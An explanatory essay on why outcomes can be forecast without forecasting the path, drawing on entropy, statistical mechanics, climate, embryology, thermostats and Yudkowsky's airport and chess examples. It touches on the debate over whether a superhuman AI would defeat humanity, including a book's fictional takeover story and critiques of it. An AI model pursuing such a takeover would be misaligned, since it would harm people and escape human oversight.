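# When an outcome can be predicted without predicting the path to it

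## What it means to predict an outcome without its path

People can often predict how a process will end with little idea of how it will get there. An ice cube in a glass of warm water will melt, though nobody can say where any one of its molecules will be ten minutes from now. A strong chess program will beat an amateur, even though the amateur can't guess its next move. The outcome is the feature of the end state that the forecaster predicts, such as who won or whether the ice has melted. The trajectory, or path, is the full sequence of states or moves leading to that end state. Physics, biology, economics and sport all have examples of such forecasts, including many that fail. The idea also matters in arguments about artificial intelligence, because some researchers expect humanity to lose a contest with a superhuman AI but don't claim to know how it would happen.

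Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) illustrates the puzzle with a drive to the airport. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, imagines visiting a distant city where a local friend offers him a lift. The visitor doesn't know the neighbourhood and can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each intersection. But he is confident enough of reaching the airport to get into the car when his flight is about to leave. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived on the other side of town, even though every turn would be different.

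Yudkowsky contrasts this with a coin that someone turns over once a minute, starting from heads. We can predict that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without picturing each turn. But the same rule also lets us predict how the coin will land at any minute before that, such as tails at minute 37, while the visitor's model of the drive predicts where it ends and almost nothing in between.

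The essay's other example is a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart move by move. Asked for either man's next move, he would name whatever looked best to him, so he would make the same prediction for both. He explains his belief that Kasparov is the better player as a belief about the final position. He puts more probability on positions that count as wins for Kasparov, and less on draws and wins for Mr. G. The class of wins for Kasparov is vast and vague, but the forecast can still be wrong, because the game could end in any of a vast number of other positions.

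To predict the outcome of the drive, the visitor has to know that the friend wants to get the visitor to the flight, plans well enough to do it, and knows the city. More generally, a forecaster has to know someone's goal and their ability to reach it. Knowing the city is a relation between the friend and the city, and the visitor can be confident of it without knowing a single street. The forecast becomes unreliable if the friend has just moved to town or secretly hopes the guest will stay another night. Ability also depends on what stands in the way. Nobody is trying to stop the friend from reaching the airport, but Mr. G is trying to stop Kasparov from winning, so the forecast of a Kasparov win is reliable only to the extent that Kasparov is the stronger player.

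The observation is much older than AI. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings move straight towards a magnet, and if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds a way round. "With the lover it is the end which is fixed," James wrote. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian who knows physics but has no notion of beliefs or wishes (the passage also appears in his book *The Intentional Stance*). Both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, repeating that her caller will be home within the hour with the boss and should pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts from this alone that a car will pull up at the house. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating the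 physical course of everything involved, including every turn and every use of the brakes.

James's card also suggests a rough test, which is to interfere with the path and see whether the outcome still happens. Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* reached a similar idea by discussing pinball. One wrote that nobody can calculate a ball's path off the bumpers, yet everybody knows that it will drop into the hole at the bottom, and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" Another answered that the ball ends up there because it goes down next from almost every point it can reach. If someone raises or blocks the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, whereas a driver who meets a closed road goes around it. Both outcomes are predictable, but the forecaster needs to know the machine's layout to predict where the ball will end up, and the driver's aim and competence to predict where the driver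 will.

Yudkowsky had answered the complaint that his forecasts were untestable by saying that end points are easier to predict than intermediate points. In the discussion under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024), Matthew Barnett, who thinks extinction from AI is much less likely than MIRI does, called this "a cop-out" because it would reverse the usual pattern in forecasting without good reason. Others replied that scientists can project the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months ahead. Barnett answered that this compares averages with single values. The equivalent claim would be that the climate of 2100 is easier to predict than the climate of 2040, which he thought was false.

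The two sides were partly talking past each other, because three separate claims go under the same slogan:

- A coarse outcome is easier to predict than the full path.
- A late state is easier to predict than an intermediate state, when the forecaster describes both equally finely.
- It is easier to say that an event will happen than to say when or how.

Climate and weather illustrate the claim about coarseness. Barnett was attacking the claim about late states.

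### Coarse outcomes and full paths

That a coarse outcome is easier to predict than the full path is a theorem. It needs a measure of uncertainty, and the standard one is Shannon entropy. If a quantity X can take various values x, and the forecaster gives each a probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

In *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?*, the information theorist Thomas Cover (1994) describes entropy as the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out a value. The true average can exceed the entropy by up to one question. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

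Now let X be the complete path and f(X) the outcome, meaning some feature that anyone holding the complete path could read off from it. Whoever learns the path learns the outcome as well, so

H(X) = H(f(X)) + H(X | f(X)),

where the last term is the uncertainty about the path that remains after one learns the outcome. That term can't be negative. So the outcome never has more entropy than the path, whatever the process, and it has strictly less whenever two or more possible paths lead to the same outcome.

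A hundred tosses of a fair coin show how large the difference can be. The path is the exact sequence of heads and tails, one of about 1.27 × 10³⁰ equally likely sequences. The other rows are features of that sequence.

| What the forecaster tries to predict | Entropy in bits | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| The exact sequence | 100 | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| The exact number of heads | 4.4 | 8% |
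| Whether the number of heads is odd or even | 1 | 50% |
| Whether there are more than 50 heads | 0.995 | 54% |
| Whether there are more than 30 heads | 0.0006 | 99.996% |

The forecast of more than 30 heads is almost certain to be right. Whether the number of heads is odd or even is 99 bits easier to predict than the exact sequence, as the theorem implies, but the forecaster still can't do better than a guess. Similarly, the winner of a chess match between two equal players is far easier to predict than the list of moves, but still too uncertain to bet on.

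So the theorem alone doesn't show that any particular outcome is predictable. It compares the outcome with a path that nobody could hope to guess, and almost anything looks easy to predict by comparison. To call an outcome predictable, a forecaster has to show that its probability is close to one, which requires knowing something about the process.

Sometimes we can predict an outcome just by knowing that it covers nearly all the possibilities. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, give the example of a lottery ticket in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*). Nobody knows which numbers a buyer will pick or which numbers will come up, but we can still predict very confidently that the buyer will lose. One reader of the 2008 essay objected to this kind of forecast, writing that to be 99.9999% sure of landing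 in a class that contains 99.9999% of all states is to know nothing.

The forecast of the coin tosses still depends on knowing that they are independent of one another. If the first toss somehow decided the other 99, the sequence would be all heads or all tails. The path would be much easier to predict, with one bit of entropy instead of a hundred, but the outcome would be much harder to predict, because the chance of more than 30 heads would fall from 99.996% to 50%.

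The airport is a different kind of target because it takes up a tiny share of the city, and a car that turned at random at every intersection would hardly ever end up there. Counting possibilities therefore makes the forecast look unlikely. The visitor's confidence comes entirely from knowledge about the driver, and if that knowledge is wrong, there is no other reason to believe the forecast. This difference matters when applying the lottery example to a case where somebody is steering.

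In the online *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn readers not to treat the book's fictional account of an AI takeover as a prediction, because a story made of individually plausible choices soon becomes very unlikely as a whole. (If each of ten details has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance.) They add that an outcome can be more predictable than the pathway because many paths lead to the same destination. The multiplication is right, but we can't infer how other stories end from the fact that one story is unlikely, so the claim that most of them end the same way needs its own evidence.

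### Late states and intermediate states

The theorem about coarse outcomes does not help with Barnett's complaint, because it compares features of a path only with the path itself, not with each other. The state of a process at minute ten and its state at minute sixty are both features of the same path. Whether the later state is easier to predict depends on the process.

One participant in the 2024 discussion offered a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute as a "very dumb example". Nobody can predict when the atom will decay, but anyone can be confident that it will decay within an hour. An atom's chance of surviving halves with each half-life, so it has a 1-in-4 chance of surviving two, as Quanta Magazine's *Insights puzzle* (2017) explains. This atom has about one chance in a thousand of surviving ten minutes, and about one in a billion billion of surviving an hour.

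The atom's very near future is also easy to predict, because one second from now it will almost certainly (98.9%) still be intact. The uncertainty rises to a full bit at one minute, when the atom is equally likely to be intact or decayed, and then falls. Barnett's rule that the nearer state is easier to predict therefore holds only for the first minute.

How far ahead a forecast must look to be reliable also depends on exactly how the outcome is worded. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a pound of radioactive material, which could contain about 2⁸⁸ atoms and would need 88 half-lives before the expected number of undecayed atoms fell to one. With a half-life of one minute, more than 200 million atoms would still be undecayed after an hour. One can therefore predict with near certainty that a particular atom will have decayed by then, even though some of the others almost certainly won't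 have.

Other processes get steadily harder to predict the further ahead one looks, as Barnett expects. Take an imaginary lamp that is on now and has a 10% chance of switching, on to off or off to on, in each minute. It has a 90% chance of being on a minute from now, about 66% after five minutes, about 55% after ten and almost exactly 50% after an hour. Cover proves that for processes in equilibrium, meaning those whose overall statistics have stopped changing, uncertainty about the future given the present state never shrinks as one looks further ahead. Matthew Roughan's lecture notes *Information Theory* (2013) say that "we know less and less about the state" the further ahead we look.

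This result does not apply to the atom because the atom is not in equilibrium. It is changing from one condition to another and does not change back. Cover's paper also has a result for this kind of case, which explains the difference between the atom and the lamp. Many random processes are Markov processes, in which the chances for the next state depend only on the present state. For these, Cover shows that the distance between the forecaster's current probabilities and the process's long-run probabilities never grows. The distance here is relative entropy, a measure of how easily two sets of probabilities can be told apart. If the process settles down to a single set of long-run probabilities, a forecast for the distant future no longer depends on the starting point and just gives those probabilities.

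How well the outcome can be predicted then depends on how concentrated the long-run probabilities are. For the atom, all of the probability ends up on "decayed", while for the lamp it ends up split evenly between on and off. Cover points out that a forecaster who starts out knowing nothing, with every state equally likely, can become more certain by looking further ahead if the process favours some states in the long run. The visitor in the car is in roughly this position, with no idea where in the city the drive begins but a firm idea of where it ends.

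In the same discussion, Barnett conceded that the end state of a chemical reaction can be easier to predict than the stages before it, because chemists have strong theoretical and empirical reasons to expect a particular equilibrium. But he denied that anyone had given comparable reasons for predicting the aftermath of advanced AI. On that reading, the disagreement is about whether a given process is likely to end in one of a small set of states, and there is no general rule that end points are easier or harder to predict than the paths to them.

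Another participant made a different argument for Barnett's side: people who know how something ends usually know something about the middle. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say beforehand where it will appear in the sky, and people who forecast millions of Covid infections at five months also had figures for two months. The participant asked only for the intermediate predictions that follow from the theory behind the forecast, which seems fair. Even the visitor in the car can predict, for instance, that the friend won't stop for a long lunch and will try to get back on course after a wrong turn. If the friend did stop for a long lunch, the visitor would have good reason to doubt the forecast well before the flight left.

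### Whether, when and how

In one sense, the claim that it is easier to predict that an event will happen than when is another case of the theorem about coarseness. Anyone who knows when or how an event will happen, or that it never will, also knows whether it will happen. Extending the deadline also can't make the event less likely to happen in time, since an event that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100.

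Yudkowsky and Soares build on this in a passage from their book, quoted in an online *Book Review*. They write that it is very difficult to predict when things will happen, or who will do them and in what order, but relatively easy to notice that the laws of physics allow something and predict that someone will eventually do it. A participant in the 2024 discussion had used flight as an example, saying that Leonardo da Vinci could see from birds that flying was possible, and therefore that people might manage it, even though he got the design of the machine wrong.

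But a longer deadline guarantees only that the probability won't fall, not that it will get close to one. How high it gets depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the next interval given that it hasn't happened yet. An event with a constant 10% chance of happening each year has a 99.5% chance of happening within 50 years. If the chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the probability that the event ever happens is only about 19%. Someone who says "sooner or later" is assuming that something will keep the hazard rate from shrinking like this, and that assumption needs defending as much as a specific date would.

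Undated forecasts also have a drawback, because no observation before the event can prove them wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) used this to sharpen Barnett's objection. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and no testable predictions about earlier ones. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already answered an earlier form of the charge in the 2024 discussion. He argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If both make the same predictions up to some time, neither can be tested against the other before then, and calling only one of them unfalsifiable misuses the word.

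Kokotajlo has the logic right, but it does nothing to support the forecast of doom. If two theories agree about everything before the end, then nothing that happens before the end can favour either of them, and people will go on believing whichever they found more plausible at the start. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, and the obvious place to look is other processes that have already run their course. In some of those, the ending was predictable and the path was not. In others, the ending was as much of a surprise as everything before it. Eight conditions could account for the difference:

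- The result adds up many small parts that vary independently, so that their accidents cancel out.
- Someone or something pursues an objective and corrects its course after each disturbance.
- Selection keeps favouring the same traits for as long as the process runs.
- Fixed rules push very different participants towards the same result.
- One side has a known skill gap, and the contest contains enough decisive events (points, goals, battles) for the gap to show.
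- Early luck does not reinforce itself, so a side that gets ahead by accident gains no further advantage from being ahead.
- The pressure towards an event lasts until the event happens.
- Many independent routes lead to the outcome, and no single cause can block them all.

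## Melting ice and the behaviour of very large numbers

In the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide forecasts into hard calls and easy calls. One of their easy calls is that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water. They write that the uncertainty about its molecules "adds up to a near-certain prediction". Quirk quotes the passage in a review and liked it as a starting point, but complained that the comparison with physics suggests the confidence of a natural law. How much of that confidence carries over to other forecasts depends on why we can be so confident that the ice will melt.

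### Counting the arrangements

Physicists describe the contents of the glass at two levels. A microstate gives the exact position and velocity of every molecule, while a macrostate gives only a few bulk quantities, such as the temperature and the mass of ice. Very many microstates share the same macrostate.

Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, uses a gas in a box to explain how macrostates differ in size. Far more microstates have the gas spread evenly through the box than have it all in the left half, although the laws of motion do not favour an individual microstate of either kind. Any molecule could be in either half, so requiring all N of them to be on the left cuts the number of microstates by a factor of 2ᴺ. With 100 molecules the factor is about 10³⁰. With 10²⁰ molecules, roughly a teaspoon of air, it has about 3 × 10¹⁹ digits. For comparison, *Boltzmann's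 Entropy and Large Deviation Lyapunov Functionals* (2011) mentions the volume of the known universe divided by the volume of a proton, which has fewer than 130 digits.

We can do the same count for the ice using ordinary measurements, thanks to a formula from the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann:

S = k log W

Here W is the number of microstates in a macrostate, S is its thermodynamic entropy, and k is a constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Suppose someone drops a 30-gram ice cube at 0 °C into 200 grams of water at 80 °C in an insulated glass. Melting the cube takes about 10,000 joules, the water ends up at about 59 °C, and the total entropy rises by about 10.4 joules per kelvin. Dividing that rise by k shows that the melted macrostate contains e^(7.5 × 10²³) times as many microstates as the one with the cube still whole, a factor with about 330 billion trillion digits.

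This forecast requires the weights and temperatures of the ice and the water, because they can change the outcome. If the same cube goes into only 30 grams of water at 60 °C, the water can supply enough heat to melt only about three quarters of it. The largest macrostate is then a mixture of ice and water at 0 °C. Predicting that the cube will melt completely would be wrong, even though the molecules are just as hard to follow as before.

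The count alone doesn't show that the molecules ever reach the largest macrostate. Lebowitz (2021), in *Microscopic Origins of Macroscopic Behavior*, calls the counting argument the correct explanation of what people observe but "very far from a mathematical theorem", and adds that it gives no quantitative information about how long anything takes. Some microstates of warm water would even turn back into hot water with an ice cube in it. In classical mechanics, if every molecule's velocity were reversed after the cube had melted, the cube would form again. Goldstein, following Boltzmann, answers that such microstates make up a vanishingly small share of the macrostate.

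Full proofs exist only for simple systems. Oscar Lanford's 1975 theorem for a thin gas holds for about a fifth of the average time between a molecule's collisions. *Heat flows from hot to cold* (2024) proves that heat spreads out evenly from any starting state of a given energy, but only in a toy model of a one-dimensional solid.

Some materials get stuck on the way to equilibrium. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, give the example of spin glasses, disordered magnets with high energy barriers between their many possible arrangements. At low temperatures they can take geological ages to reach equilibrium, so the size of the macrostates is a poor guide to what state they will be in next week. Ice in hot water has no such barrier to cross, which we know mostly from having watched it melt.

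### Why molecular chaos does no harm

The motion of the molecules is extremely sensitive to small disturbances. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) recounts the physicist Michael Berry's calculation for a box of gas. The gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe is enough to make the molecules' paths unpredictable after about fifty collisions, which in air takes less than a hundred-millionth of a second. But the electron only replaces one microstate with another. Nearly all the possible resulting microstates look the same in bulk and lead to the same macrostate, so the forecast is unaffected.

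Chaotic motion does not by itself explain why the ice melts. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024), a review of the field, says that chaos is neither necessary nor sufficient for the standard bulk predictions to hold. It describes simulations of a chain of rotators that is chaotic at high temperatures, but whose specific heat (the energy needed to warm it by one degree) does not match the prediction. The specific heat of the Toda lattice, a chain of particles whose motion is regular, does match. The review favours the mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin's explanation that the predictions hold because there are very many particles and physicists ask only about quantities, such as energy and pressure, that add up small contributions from all of them.

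Nor does the ice melt because of anyone's uncertainty. Shalizi and Moore make fun of the idea that entropy purely measures what an observer doesn't know, since it would imply that "an ice-cube melts when I become sufficiently ignorant of it". Read literally, the book's sentence about uncertainty adding up is wrong in a similar way. Uncertainty about the parts cancels out only under particular conditions. A lawyer who has no idea how any of twelve jurors will vote, for example, can't add up those uncertainties to predict the verdict with near certainty.

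### Averages and correlated parts

The main condition is independence. If N parts vary independently around the same mean, each with a typical deviation of σ, their average has a typical deviation of only σ/√N, because highs in some parts cancel lows in others. When σ is as large as the mean, the average of 100 parts is typically off by 10%, and the average of 10²⁴ parts, about the number of molecules in the 30-gram cube, is typically off by one part in a trillion.

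Now suppose that every pair of parts has a correlation ρ, so that when one part is high the others tend to be high too. The variance of the total then includes N variances of σ² each and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by N² gives

variance of the average = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

As N grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero but the first one stays the same, so the variance of the average never falls below ρσ².

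| Number of parts | Typical error of the average, independent parts | Typical error of the average, correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.0000000001% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.01 between parts is hard to notice in a few pairs, but it makes the average of a trillion trillion parts no more reliable than the average of a hundred independent ones.

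An insurer faces the same problem. If it covers 10,000 scattered houses and each has a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, it can expect about 100 claims, give or take 10. If the houses all stand in one valley, and there is a 1% chance each year of a flood that destroys them all, the expected number of claims is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. The flood is a common cause, meaning a shared factor that makes apparently separate events happen together, and insuring more houses in the same valley does not reduce the risk.

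Molecules do interact, so physicists have to explain why they behave almost as if they were independent. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* credits the explanation to Peter Mazur and J. van der Linden, who extended Khinchin's result to particles with short-range forces. If we divide a substance into large blocks, the blocks affect one another only across their surfaces, and the energy exchanged there is tiny compared with the energy inside. The energies of the blocks are therefore nearly independent. Mazur and van der Linden's result allows for exceptions at particular temperatures where the substance may change phase. For instance, we can't work out how much of the water in a glass is ice just from knowing that it is at exactly 0 °C. This problem doesn't affect the forecast for the hot water, because the glass ends up at 59 °C.

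### Which details a forecaster can ignore

For most processes outside physics, nobody can count the microstates or measure the correlations. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed learning from the results instead. In *Macroscopic Prediction* (1985), he argued that if a bulk result is reproducible, then "all microscopic details that were not reproduced, must be irrelevant" for predicting it. *An Undergraduate Reading Of*, a reader's notes on that paper, quotes the principle in full. People who put ice in hot water control the amounts and temperatures but never the positions of the molecules, which are different every time. The ice still melts every time, so the positions can't matter for predicting that it will melt.

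The reasoning works only if the details have varied. Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain because the air pressure is lower, but someone who boils it only at sea level, where the pressure is nearly the same in every trial, will find that it boils at 100 °C every time and may conclude that only heat matters. The reasoning also requires repetition. If an outcome has happened only once, or hasn't happened yet, the principle can't be used to tell which of its details matter.

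Jaynes combined this with a rule from the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, which is to predict the final state that can come about "in the greatest number of ways" while agreeing with what is known about the bulk quantities. According to the notes, Jaynes also hoped to use the rule in biology and economics. He warned that the predicted state there would not outnumber the others by nearly as much as in thermodynamics, so forecasters would need more information to compensate. The discussion of the notes, *Naive Comments*, quotes Jaynes as writing that we feel we understand the motives of individual people, yet the swings of an economy made up of millions of them "leave us bewildered".

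A forecaster also has to choose the right bulk quantities. Shalizi and Moore propose that a set of quantities is good if their present values predict the future as well as the whole history of past observations would. If the history improves the prediction, a variable is missing. For example, an iron magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields previously applied to it, but that history no longer matters once the description includes the magnet's present magnetisation.

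They also compare how well each level of description predicts its own future. For a cubic centimetre of argon, specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of those, or 87%, carry information about the energy a millisecond later. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them carry information about the microstate a nanosecond later, an interval a million times shorter. So the coarse description mostly leaves out information that would not help predict the energy, rather than simply blurring the fine one.

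Sometimes nobody can say in advance which variables will be needed. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and collaborators have argued this about evolution, which keeps producing new functions and niches that no one could have listed in advance. Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, proves a version of the claim for an artificial system. The complete list of candidate variables is known from the start, and an algorithm can compute which of them matter at a given time. But no algorithm can decide, for every variable on the list, whether it will *ever* matter. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any computer program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. The proof for the artificial system applies only if the system is infinite. In a finite system, an exhaustive search would answer the question, although it might take too long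 to be practical.

People have known for more than a century which variables they need to predict melting ice. But a strategist in 1900 listing the quantities that decide wars would have included troops, ships, coal and railways, and not uranium.

### Weather and climate

The atmosphere lies between the ice cube and human affairs, because it has far more than 10²⁴ parts but they share large-scale winds and currents. In 1975 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz distinguished two kinds of forecast for it. In the first, the forecaster measures the present state and works out what it will become, as weather forecasters do. In the second, the forecaster asks how the long-run statistics depend on conditions imposed from outside, such as sunlight and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Anyone can make a simple forecast of the second kind, such as that next July in Chicago will be warmer than next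 January, without measuring today's air.

Forecasts from the present state eventually fail however good the measurements are. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* contrasts two of Lorenz's models. In his 1963 model, a forecaster could predict as far ahead as they liked by making the initial error small enough. In a later paper, he argued that in some fluids, two nearly identical states become as different as two random ones within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". AI Impacts, a research group, puts the limit for day-to-day weather at about 10 days, and notes that statistical predictions remain possible beyond it. Forecasters haven't reached the theoretical limit yet. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* notes that the butterfly effect is not what currently limits forecasts. It also reports a study by Selz and Craig,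 which found that small disturbances grow much more slowly in AI weather models than in the real atmosphere.

Climate projections have a fairly good record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, compared 17 projections of global temperature, from models published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, and the number rose to 14 after adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual greenhouse gases and other influences. A well-known 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues ran about 50% too warm, mainly because it assumed too much heating from greenhouse gases. Newer models are not always better. In 2022 Hausfather and other climate scientists warned in *Nature* that some of the latest generation projected more warming than other evidence supported.

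In several of these cases, the modellers predicted the atmosphere's response more accurately than they predicted emissions. This supports Barnett's point that the climate of 2100 is harder to predict than that of 2040, because emissions have more time to depart from what anyone assumed. The difference between climate and weather shows that we can predict an outcome further ahead than we can predict the path to it, but only while we know the outside conditions. For the climate, those conditions include human decisions.

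### Contests between agents

A glass of water in a warm kitchen will not turn into ice cubes by itself, because the macrostates with ice in them are far too small. But if someone in the house wants ice and owns a working freezer, there will probably be ice by the evening. Total entropy still rises because the freezer heats the room, but the forecast depends on the person and the freezer, just as the airport forecast depended on the driver. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* wrote that an increase in entropy moves towards a wide set of states, while an optimisation process moves towards a narrow one.

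Counting arrangements would also give the wrong answer about human survival so far. Almost every possible arrangement of the atoms on Earth has no living person in it, but people have existed for about 300,000 years because they eat, find shelter and recover from injuries. The count would be relevant to human extinction if a powerful AI were going to rearrange those atoms with no regard for people. But that is a claim about the AI's aims, and the ice cube provides no evidence for it.

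A contest also involves few decision-makers. Suppose the outcome depends on the average of ten leaders' decisions. If they decide independently, the average still varies about 32% as much as a single decision does. But leaders read the same reports and watch one another, so their decisions can be correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure rises to 61%, which is more variation than the average of three independent decisions would have. Often the decisions aren't averaged at all, because one government's refusal to sign a treaty can undo the effect of everyone else's consent.

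Unlike molecules, people also react to forecasts. *The Structure of Opacity* gives the examples of a market forecast that moves the market and a political forecast that changes turnout. Quirk writes that the people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything within decades were right about the danger but wrong about "humanity's ability to decide not to die". The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* partly allows for such reactions, because it is a conditional. Readers who respond by stopping anyone from building a superhuman AI would not prove the forecast wrong. But the defenders in a contest with such an AI would also have read the forecast and could prepare for it, so the reaction affects what happens if the AI is built as well as whether it is built.

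Predictions described as "easy calls" can differ greatly in how confident we should be in them. Quirk's list of the book's easy calls includes the prediction that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant whose plane broke up in the air in 1972, would die. She survived, and Yudkowsky and Soares use the case as a reminder that easy calls can fail. Lottery tickets win jackpots every month, even though each one was almost sure to lose. But nobody has ever seen an ice cube survive in a large glass of hot water, and the size of the macrostates gives us no reason to expect that anyone ever will.

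The ice cube shows that someone can be confident of an ending without being able to describe the steps. Jaynes's principle can apply to agents too. If a chess player keeps beating many opponents in games that are all different, the particular moves can't be what decides who wins, and a forecaster can leave them out. The forecaster's confidence then comes from the record of games, and is weaker for an opponent or a kind of game that the record doesn't include.

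## Thermostats, embryos and pendulums that settle into an end state

In 1891, the embryologist Hans Driesch set out to confirm that each of the first two cells of an embryo can build only its own half of the animal. Wilhelm Roux had reached that conclusion by killing one cell of two-celled frog embryos with a hot needle and watching the other grow into half an embryo. Kearl's *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development* describes how Driesch instead separated the cells of sea urchin embryos, shaking them in sea water until he had about fifty single cells. At first, each cell divided as it would have in a whole embryo. Thirty survived these early divisions, and by the next day they had grown into complete larvae that were smaller than normal.

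The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who founded general systems theory, called this equifinality: reaching the same end state from different starting points or by different paths. It has limits even in sea urchins. If Driesch shook the embryos too soon after the first division, they came out oddly shaped. According to Kearl, in 1910 Jesse McClendon separated frog cells and got the same result as Driesch, which suggests that Roux got half-embryos because he left the dead cell attached. Later experiments showed that animals differ in how far their early cells can make up for missing ones.

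Von Bertalanffy associated equifinality with open systems, which exchange matter or energy with their surroundings. A bath with the tap off and the plug in stays at its starting level. But if the tap adds 10 litres a minute and a tenth of the contents drains away each minute, more water comes in than goes out when the bath holds under 100 litres, and less when it holds over 100. A bath that starts empty and one that starts with 200 litres will both be within about 5 litres of 100 after half an hour.

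Closed systems can also reach the same end state from many starting states, as the ice in the insulated glass does from any arrangement of its molecules. But because no heat can enter or leave the glass, its final temperature depends on how much heat it contained at the start. The bath's final level doesn't depend on how much water it started with, so someone who finds 100 litres in it can't work out how much it held an hour ago.

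### How a thermostat holds a temperature

If hair blocks half of the bath's drain, the water will settle at 200 litres instead of 100. A thermostat, by contrast, can hold a room at the same temperature even when conditions change. It measures the temperature and switches the heater on when the room is slightly below a setting such as 20 °C, and off when it is slightly above. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the response reduces the error that triggered it.

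Suppose a room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. It has a 2,000-watt heater, and each person in it gives off about 100 watts.

| Outside temperature | People in the room | Share of the time the heater is on | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 0 | 25% | 20 °C |
| 10 °C | 0 | 50% | 20 °C |
| 10 °C | 5 | 25% | 20 °C |
| −5 °C | 0 | 100% | 15 °C |
| 15 °C | 10 | 0% | 25 °C |

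In the first three rows, someone who knows nothing about the weather or the guests can predict the temperature but not the heating. The temperature stays the same because the heating changes to cancel out everything else. In the last two rows, the forecast of 20 °C fails. On the very cold night, the heater runs constantly but can't keep the room at 20 °C, and at the party, it is already off and can't cool the room.

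A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence*, whom another reader addressed as Richard, used the thermostat to argue that there was nothing strange about Yudkowsky's drive to the airport. He said that all control systems behave like this because "the actions were chosen to produce the result", and that we can detect a control system inside a black box by noticing that the result stays the same while the actions vary. The other reader replied that Richard was just repeating Yudkowsky's point.

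They agreed on most of it. Richard added that the process doesn't need intelligence, and for a thermostat we can also work out exactly where the forecast will fail. But a thermostat is a poor model of a chess champion in two ways. Anyone with a record of the weather and the guests could calculate when the heater would switch on, but most of us couldn't calculate Kasparov's moves even from a full list of his opponent's. The opponent also looks for the moves that Kasparov will find hardest to answer, whereas cold weather doesn't get worse in response to the heating.

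### Rolling downhill and planning ahead

The reader who asked whether gravity was a genius made a similar complaint, that a pinball also ends up somewhere predictable. One answer was that gravity never makes water flow uphill so that it can flow much further downhill later. A ball rolls to wherever is lower right now, so a small ridge can keep it out of a deep hole forever. By contrast, a driver will head away from the airport to get onto a motorway that leads there. Someone objected that superfluids, such as extremely cold liquid helium, do climb out of their containers. Another reader replied that even superfluids don't move to a higher energy state to reach a lower one later.

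Another commenter argued that the chances of each bounce are enough to predict where a pinball will end up, but the chances of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict who wins. Strictly, this is wrong, because we could calculate the chance of a win if we knew the right probabilities for both players in every position that could arise. But nobody has those probabilities, so in practice we still need to know Kasparov's goal and ability.

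Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), covers both the ball and the driver. It uses two ideas from the mathematics of change. An attractor is a state, or set of states, toward which a system moves and where it then stays, and its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the system ends up there. Flint's definition has three parts:

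- The system tends to move towards a small set of target states.
- It does so from anywhere in a much larger basin of attraction.
- It continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a plan. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders replace it and still finish the house. Billiard balls have no such tendency, and moving one a few inches while the others are rolling changes where they all stop. Melting ice also fails the test, in its case because the melted macrostate isn't a small target.

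Flint also compares a ball in a valley with the same ball and a robot that aims to get it to the bottom. Both systems recover if someone pushes the ball, but only the one with the robot is likely to recover if someone builds a barrier across the slope. *Defining optimization*, a later discussion of the same problem, calls the simple kind "boring optimization", since people usually use "optimization" for something surprising or impressive. Boring systems are often the safest to forecast, because it is easier to find out what would stop them.

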